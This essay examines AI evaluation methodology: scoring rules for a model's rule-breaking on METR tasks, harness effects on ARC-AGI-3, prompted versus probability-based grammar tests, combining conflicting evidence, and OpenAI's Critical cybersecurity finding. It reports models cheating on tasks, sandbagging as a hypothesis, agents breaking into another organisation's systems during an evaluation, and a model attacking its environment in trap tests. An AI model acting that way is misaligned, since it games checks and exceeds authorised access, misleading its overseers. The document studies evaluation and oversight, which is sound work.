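The 11.3-hour figure estimates the length of task that Sol will complete within the rules half the time. It probably understates the model's skill, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks where it broke the rules legitimately if it had tried. The figure of over 270 hours covers tasks that Sol can pass by any means. Those hours are misleading because METR timed people solving the tasks properly, and finding a loophole in a 100-hour task might take an hour.

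The 71-hour figure would be a fair estimate of what Sol can do without cheating if Sol had cheated at random, but the estimate is too high if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

The two extreme rules give a range for honest skill. In the example, the model would have solved between 40% and 80% of the tasks honestly, depending on how it would have done on the four where it cheated. This assumes the evaluators caught all the cheating, since any they missed would lower the bottom of the range. The evaluators could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

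Comparisons between models need to score cheating the same way for every model. Transformer puts Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which is fair in that METR normally counts cheating as failure. But this rule lowers Sol's score more than that of a model that seldom cheats, so Sol could rank lower without being less skilled.

Even when everyone agrees which runs succeeded, the horizon depends on the fitted curve. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than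 moving from 30 minutes to five hours. The paper's estimates also predicted results left out of the fitting better than the standard estimates did.

METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present its November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing an AI evaluation. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks should make estimates of long time horizons depend less on the shape of the curve, but evaluators will still have to decide how to score a model that cheats.

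### What the model can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both scores came from the same games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish.

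The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

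OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's earlier test of these features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also showed a large gain.

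ARC Prize also used different settings for how much Astra reasons when it obtained the model's two headline scores. ARC Prize's full results separate this change from the other one.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

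At maximum effort, changing only the harness changes the score by about 36 percentage points. The harness also affects what an evaluator would conclude about reasoning effort, which seems to matter a great deal under the Standard harness and hardly at all under the Provider Adapter. This may be partly because a model with access to its earlier reasoning has less to work out at each move. But the Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that extra effort can't raise them much.

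The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing Astra with another developer's model, or with Sol, which scored 7.8% under it. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness and effort setting.

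To compare the two models at their best, we would need Sol's score under the Provider Adapter on the same unpublished games. We can't use Sol's 38.3% instead, because it comes from the public games, which seem to be easier for Sol. It scored 13.3% on them even under the official harness.

The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since any developer can use the same features. The Standard harness therefore understates the model's practical ability. ARC Prize keeps it because it thinks a future system with general, human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions.

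Better harnesses can also stop a test from distinguishing between models. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level, though the model had previously scored only 30.2%. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

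Human results can also seem to conflict. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable if some people finish it, while the score also depends on how efficiently each person plays.

### Reading probabilities or asking for a judgement

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. An evaluator can therefore test a model's grammar by checking whether it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The evaluator can instead show the model both sentences and ask which is correct.

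*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) contrasts two ways to test a model. For example, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. A model may fail the second test because it hasn't learned the grammar or because it can't report what it has learned.

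Hu and Levy tested six models, all now very old, both by measuring the probabilities they assigned to words and by prompting them for judgements. The probabilities generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less the further the prompted question was from predicting a word. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted judgement isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

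Chen and Jumelet (2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in a single inflection. Three of their four methods, which they call discriminative, compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The sentences appear alone, after a short introduction in English, or after one in the language being tested. The fourth method asks the model which sentence is correct and tells it to answer 1 or 2.

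For the largest model in each of six families, the discriminative methods averaged between 78% and 84%, depending on the method and on whether the model had been through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. The prompted judgements averaged about 70%. Guessing would score 50%. These averages conceal large differences between the post-trained models:

| Post-trained model | Probabilities of the sentences alone | Prompted judgement |
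|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| TinyAya | 74.6% | 54.8% |

Gemma 4 ranks fifth by one method and first by the other. Llama 3 does little better than guessing when asked for a judgement, yet it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability almost as often as Gemma 3 does. The gap between the methods differs from model to model, so adding ten points to every prompted score would not remove it. Chen and Jumelet conclude that prompted judgements reflect both grammatical knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and that the balance between the two varies by model family.

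Gemma 4's result also shows that probabilities aren't always the more favourable measure. Post-training lowered its score by 9.5 points when Chen and Jumelet compared the sentences' probabilities, but by only two points when they asked the model for a judgement. The format may explain some of this, because they used a chat layout for post-trained models and plain text for the others. Adding an introduction in the language being tested also raised scores, mostly for languages with little text online, so sentence probabilities measured without one probably understate what models know about those languages.

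All four methods used the same sentence pairs, which software had generated from existing grammatical annotations. A pair with the wrong sentence marked as correct would distort all four scores. The pairs also cover only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, so even if the four scores matched, they wouldn't measure how well a model handles word order.

A publisher choosing a model to check grammar should care more about the prompted judgements, while a linguist studying what a model learned from text should start with the probabilities. But the linguist may not have access to them. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its models.

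### Reporting the spread

Evaluators should publish each score with the choices that produced it, including the set of items, the harness, the reasoning effort and the scoring rule. METR did this for Sol's three horizons, and ARC Prize now labels the harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't mention a harness in the sentence that announces the 99.9%. TNW reports that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's score at maximum effort in the table above.

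It also matters whether users can get the settings used in the test. According to TNW, OpenAI changed Sol's published score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy.

When a test changes, the old and new results belong in separate series. METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and plotted the two sets of horizons in different colours. It also checked whether the revision affected its main finding, and found that the horizon doubled every 196 days both on the old suite and when it used new estimates wherever it had them. A spread in one model's scores may not affect a comparison with another model either. Even Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 is eight times Sol's, so Astra is better at the games whichever harness is used.

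Averaging the scores would hide these differences. The mean of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours is 117 hours, but no rule for counting cheating produces that horizon, and it doesn't predict how often Sol would complete a 117-hour task, with or without cheating. The three figures also come from the same runs, so averaging them doesn't reduce random error as averaging results from three independent sets of runs would.

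An average also depends on how many variants of each method someone tried. Post-trained Llama 3's four grammar scores average 75%, but three of them come from probabilities and one from prompting. Averaging the three first, and then averaging the result with the prompted score, gives 69%. Neither average corresponds to a way that someone would use the model.

Averaging makes sense when the weights reflect real use. If 30% of the people playing these games with Astra used the Standard harness and 70% used the Provider Adapter, all at maximum effort, their average score would be about 88%. That average would describe those users, and it would change if the share using each harness changed, even if the model stayed the same.

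## What should evaluators conclude and do while methods still disagree?

Finding out why methods disagree can take weeks, and sometimes nobody succeeds. In the meantime, evaluators have to estimate how likely the model is to have the capability, and a developer or regulator has to decide what to do about it. The estimate doesn't settle the decision, which also depends on how much harm the capability could do. An evaluator may think that a model probably can't attack a company's network and still want it under strict security because an attack could do serious damage.

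### Four policies for belief

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a well-protected company network without human help. The model fails a long practical task but passes a written security quiz, and experts who read its attack plans think they would work. As in the earlier example of one good method and two weaker ones, the practical task is right 90% of the time and the other two methods are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Before seeing the results, the evaluators thought there was a 50% chance that the model could do it.

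Evaluators who follow the majority of methods will conclude that the model can break in, while those who trust the best-validated method will conclude that it can't. Those who weight the methods by reliability will lower the probability that the model can break in from 50% to 38%. Others will report the conflict and leave the question open.

Following the majority makes sense when the methods have unrelated faults and nobody knows which is best. Trusting the best-validated method is safer when its record comes from similar models and the other methods do little better than chance. It is also safer when that method has produced a success that other people can check.

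Weighting uses more of the evidence than either policy, but it requires rough estimates of how often each method errs and how often the methods err together. The quiz and the expert ratings, for example, might both reward fluent writing about security. If they always give the same result, they should count as one piece of evidence, and the probability falls to 21%.

Withholding judgement is most useful when the evidence is nearly balanced, more is on the way, and nobody needs an answer yet.

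### Withholding judgement in a tie

In Heesen, Bright and Zucker's voting model, described earlier, an evaluator accepts the most common answer and breaks ties at random. Trpin objects in *Against methodological gambling* that voting's advantage over using a single method can depend on these random tie-breaks. The table uses the earlier case of one perfect method and two that guess among three possible answers.

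| Policy | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one method at random | 15/27 | 12/27 | 0 |
| Follow the majority and guess in ties | 17/27 | 10/27 | 0 |
| Follow the majority and withhold judgement in ties | 15/27 | 6/27 | 6/27 |

In a tie, a random guess is right a third of the time, so guessing adds 2/27 to the chance of a right answer and 4/27 to the chance of a wrong one. Evaluators who withhold judgement in a tie are right no more often than someone who picks a method at random, but wrong half as often. When they do answer, they are right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for those who guess. Trpin thinks this difference matters because false results damage trust in science among scientists and the public.

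Whether to withhold judgement depends on how bad it is to have no answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, a random pick in one of these ties is worth −1/3 on average. Withholding is better if having no answer is worth more than −1/3, even if that value is negative. Guessing becomes riskier as the number of possible answers grows. Two methods that choose among ten answers can disagree in 90 ways, and in 72 of them neither method is right.

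The case for withholding judgment is weaker when the question is whether a model has a capability, because there are only two possible answers. Three methods can't tie, so Trpin's rule would follow the majority. If two equally good methods disagree, a guess is right half the time, so withholding judgment is better only if having no answer is worth more than the average value of a right answer and a wrong one.

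Evaluators can sometimes give a partial answer when methods are tied. Trpin considers a rule that accepts only that "one of the tied answers" is correct, but points out that this may be useless, as in the conclusion that a person's income is either low or high. Such a conclusion can be very useful on an ordered scale of danger. If two methods rate a model's risk as "High" and two rate it as "Critical", evaluators can conclude that the risk is at least High, which is enough to justify all the safeguards for that level.

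Withholding judgement can also distort a larger study. Suppose a regulator follows fifty models and leaves out those with conflicting results. If conflicts are most common among new models that recognise when they are being tested, the study will underrepresent the models the regulator most needs to understand. Trpin acknowledges that discarding inconclusive cases can bias a sample in this way, and that further evidence isn't always available.

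Trpin also accepts that guessing may be better when time is short, as when a doctor must treat a patient in intensive care before the tests agree. But the doctor only has to choose a treatment, which doesn't require believing any one diagnosis. Trpin also distinguishes belief from action, and says that a policy-maker who receives no conclusion will act as if nobody had done the study. That would waste information in the network example, where the conflicting results lowered the probability from 50% to 38%, so evaluators who decline to give a verdict should still give a probability.

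### Can a rule combine unlike evidence?

To calculate that probability, evaluators need to know how strongly each result supports each hypothesis. Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, argues that scientists often know only which hypothesis a result supports more, and that no rule for combining such rankings is fully satisfactory. He adapts a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow, treating each research method as a voter and each hypothesis as a candidate. With at least two methods and three hypotheses, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

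- If every method ranks one hypothesis above another, the combined ranking does too.
- No single method always determines the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two hypotheses depends only on how the methods rank those two.
- The rule produces a combined ranking whatever rankings the methods supply.

The problem can arise when methods disagree about why a model scored low. Suppose the transcripts point to a lack of skill as the most likely explanation, followed by under-elicitation and then sandbagging. The results of changing the prompts point to under-elicitation first, then sandbagging, then a lack of skill. The probes point to sandbagging first, then a lack of skill, then under-elicitation. Two of the three methods rank a lack of skill above under-elicitation, two rank under-elicitation above sandbagging, and two rank sandbagging above a lack of skill. So whichever explanation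 evaluators choose, a majority of the methods rank another one above it.

Stegenga doesn't treat the conditions as absolute, and gives a case in which the first one fails. Two doctors each report giving the same patient a different drug that is known to help, so each report on its own makes the patient's survival more likely. But the drugs are lethal together, so the two reports combined make survival less likely.

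He also accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when scientists can measure how strongly each result supports each hypothesis. He thinks they often can't, because they have to weigh the quality, relevance and strength of the evidence, and equally rational people will do this differently.

Lehtinen (2013) replies in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence* that scientists always know something about how to weight their evidence. By choosing which results to include, they have already judged that some deserve weight and others none. If a method supplies more than a ranking, they have no good reason to discard the extra information. He illustrates this with three sources that rank three hypotheses in a cycle like the one above, and the table applies his scores to the example.

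| Explanation of the low score | Transcripts | Prompting | Probes | Total with equal weights | Total if probes count ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| Under-elicitation | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Sandbagging | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

The last column gives the probes a weight of 1 and the other methods a weight of 0.1. With equal weights, under-elicitation is the best explanation. If the evaluators learn that the probes are much more reliable than the other methods, sandbagging becomes the best explanation. The scores are invented, and adding them is cruder than multiplying likelihoods, but either set of weights resolves the cycle.

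Lehtinen advises evaluators who know nothing about the methods' relative reliability not to combine the results, but to look for that information first. They can go back to the methods to get it, whereas an election official can't keep questioning voters. Lehtinen agrees with Stegenga that combining evidence is difficult and thinks no algorithm can set the weights. But he objects that the theorem directs attention to cycles, when the harder problems are that methods report results in different forms and may measure different things.

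Lehtinen's reply is convincing about rankings, but AI evaluators still need judgement because two reasonable teams could weight the probes differently and reach different conclusions. Other fields accept such disagreement. According to *Statistics as a social activity* (Gelman and O'Rourke, 2024), statisticians use weighted averages within an analysis, but research communities combine the work of separate laboratories partly through steps such as peer review and meta-analysis. Evaluators can similarly publish a range of probabilities that covers the weights they consider reasonable. In the network example, the range would be 21% to 38%, depending on how much the quiz and the expert ratings overlap.

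### When to take precautions

A range may be enough for a decision, because a decision-maker only needs to know whether the probability is above or below some threshold. Let c be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless. Let m be the cost of missing a dangerous capability, beyond what the safeguards would have cost. If the safeguards work perfectly, the possible losses are as follows:

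| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Use safeguards | 0 | c |
| Don't use them | m | 0 |

If p is the probability that the model has the capability, using safeguards has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and doing without them has an expected loss of pm. Safeguards are the better choice when

(1 − p)c < pm, or p > c/(c + m)

The threshold is 50% if m equals c, 9% if m is ten times c, and 1% if m is a hundred times c. If safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the 9% threshold doubles to 18%.

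In the network example, even 21% is well above 9%, so the evaluators should recommend safeguards without having to agree on how to weight the methods, although the model probably can't break in. The starting probability matters more here. If they had started at 10% instead of 50%, the same results would have given only 3% to 6%, and the rule would no longer favour safeguards.

How confident evaluators need to be that a model has a capability depends on the decision at hand. An employer deciding whether to let a model repair software unsupervised might lose nine times as much by trusting an incapable model as by needlessly checking a capable one. That employer should want a probability above 90% that the model is capable before letting it work unsupervised. The same evidence could therefore justify both guarding against a skill and refusing to depend on it.

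This reasoning also applies to the dispute over influenza masks. The British guidance described droplets and contact as the more probable routes of spread but, as Stegenga notes, added that airborne spread might also occur. Knowing the more probable route wasn't enough to decide which masks to buy, because the health department also needed to compare the cost of filtering masks, which needed custom fitting, with the harm to hospital staff if influenza did spread through the air.

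Critics could object that such a rule lets weak alarms impose large burdens. Suppose that m is a hundred times c, that one model in 200 has the dangerous skill, and that an alarm sounds for 60% of the models with the skill and 20% of those without it. An alarm then raises the probability from 0.5% to 1.5%, just above the threshold, so a fifth of the harmless models would need safeguards. More than 98% of the alarms would be false.

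The figure for m is also a guess, and anyone who wants more safeguards can justify them by raising it. A developer has the opposite incentive, because it pays for the safeguards while other people suffer most of the harm. If m is ten times c but the developer counts only a tenth of m, it won't add safeguards until the probability reaches 50%.

Evaluators can partly address this by running another test. In the weak-alarm example, suppose an independent test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model. A negative result would lower the probability to about 0.2%, and the developer could drop the safeguards. Allowing for its mistakes, the test would reduce the expected loss from 0.99c to about 0.25c, so it is worth running if it costs less than about three quarters as much as needless safeguards.

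Another test helps less when the existing evidence is stronger. In the network example, where the probability is 38% and m is ten times c, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing for this decision, because even a negative result would leave a probability of 13% and the developer would keep the safeguards either way. A negative result from a test that is right 90% of the time would lower the probability to 6%, but that test would be worth only about 0.18c.

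These figures assume that the new test doesn't share faults with the old ones, which is doubtful if the model recognises when it is being tested. Evaluators should also decide beforehand which result would justify lifting the safeguards. Otherwise a developer could keep testing until it got a negative result by luck. Starting with strict limits and relaxing them later is usually safer while testing continues, particularly if the alternative is publishing the model's weights, which nobody can reverse.

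### OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra

A developer can choose safeguards before it has settled how capable a model is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes High and Critical levels that call for different safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. Treating a model as High doesn't require proof that the model has reached that level.

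A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It was still testing the model.

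Before the remaining results came in, the company tightened controls on network access and tools, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions. It had followed a similar policy in June 2025, when it described stronger safeguards against biological misuse while its models were still approaching the High level.

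Acting on a possibility fits the threshold rule, but "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. No finite set of tests can completely rule out a capability, so the phrase is true of almost any model. Readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5% or 80%, or how high it would have to be for the company to act.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. The time and computing that these precautions required are hard to isolate, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its new measures to both the early evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems during an evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging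 Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with much less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

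In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. On the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

The evidence was more incomplete than conflicting, since all the published results supported the same conclusion. The previously unknown flaws deserve the most weight, because Astra couldn't have memorised them and the software's maintainers can check them. Some judgement was still necessary, because the definition refers to many systems, while the announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system.

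Other results were reassuring. OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. This doesn't conflict with the Critical finding, which is about what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. The trap results are also weaker evidence, since a model might behave well only because it recognises the trap. OpenAI didn't rely on them alone, and added monitoring that can stop Astra if it seems to be doing something unauthorised.

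Despite the Critical finding, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's launch on 3 September with stronger protections, and the company limited access to the model's most advanced hacking skills. In tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for Sol. About one in twelve therefore got past the model's own training, though other safeguards may have stopped some of those.

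OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also slow or stop harmless work, including work by people who defend computer systems. If defenders fix fewer flaws as a result, the safeguards may cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent, and a full estimate of c would have to include that harm.

### What to report when results conflict

A report should let readers repeat the reasoning with different assumptions, so it should present the results, the weights given to them, and the decision separately. The table shows what evaluators could write about the network example, using invented test results.

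| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model break into a well-protected company network without human help? |
| Results | Practical task: no successes in 20 attempts. Quiz: 88%. Experts judged seven of ten attack plans workable. |
| Set-up | Model version, harness, reasoning effort, time allowed and scoring rule for each test |
| Reliability | The methods' verdicts were right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time on models with known abilities. |
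| Shared faults | The quiz and the expert ratings may both reward fluent writing. |
| Possible explanations | Weak harness on the practical task; leaked quiz answers; plans that look better than they are |
| Probability | 21% to 38%, starting from 50%; 3% to 6%, starting from 10% |
| Threshold | 9%, if missing the skill costs ten times as much as needless safeguards |
| Decision | Strict security now; repeat the practical task with an improved harness within a month |
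| What would change it | A probability below 9% after the repeat, under every reasonable starting figure |

The row on reliability should also state how many known cases the evaluators used, because a 90% record on ten models is much weaker evidence than the same record on a hundred. If team members disagree about the weights, the report should give each view and its probability instead of a single compromise figure.

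Evaluators should publish inconclusive results too. Trpin warns that researchers often leave them out, which biases later summaries of the evidence. A developer that published only tests with clear results would make its methods look more consistent than they are.

Reports also need dates and a record of changes, since a later test may reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's (2026) system card for Astra includes a dated log. In an entry for 22 September, the company says it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. For a disputed capability, such a log should also record each change in the estimated probability and the result that caused it.
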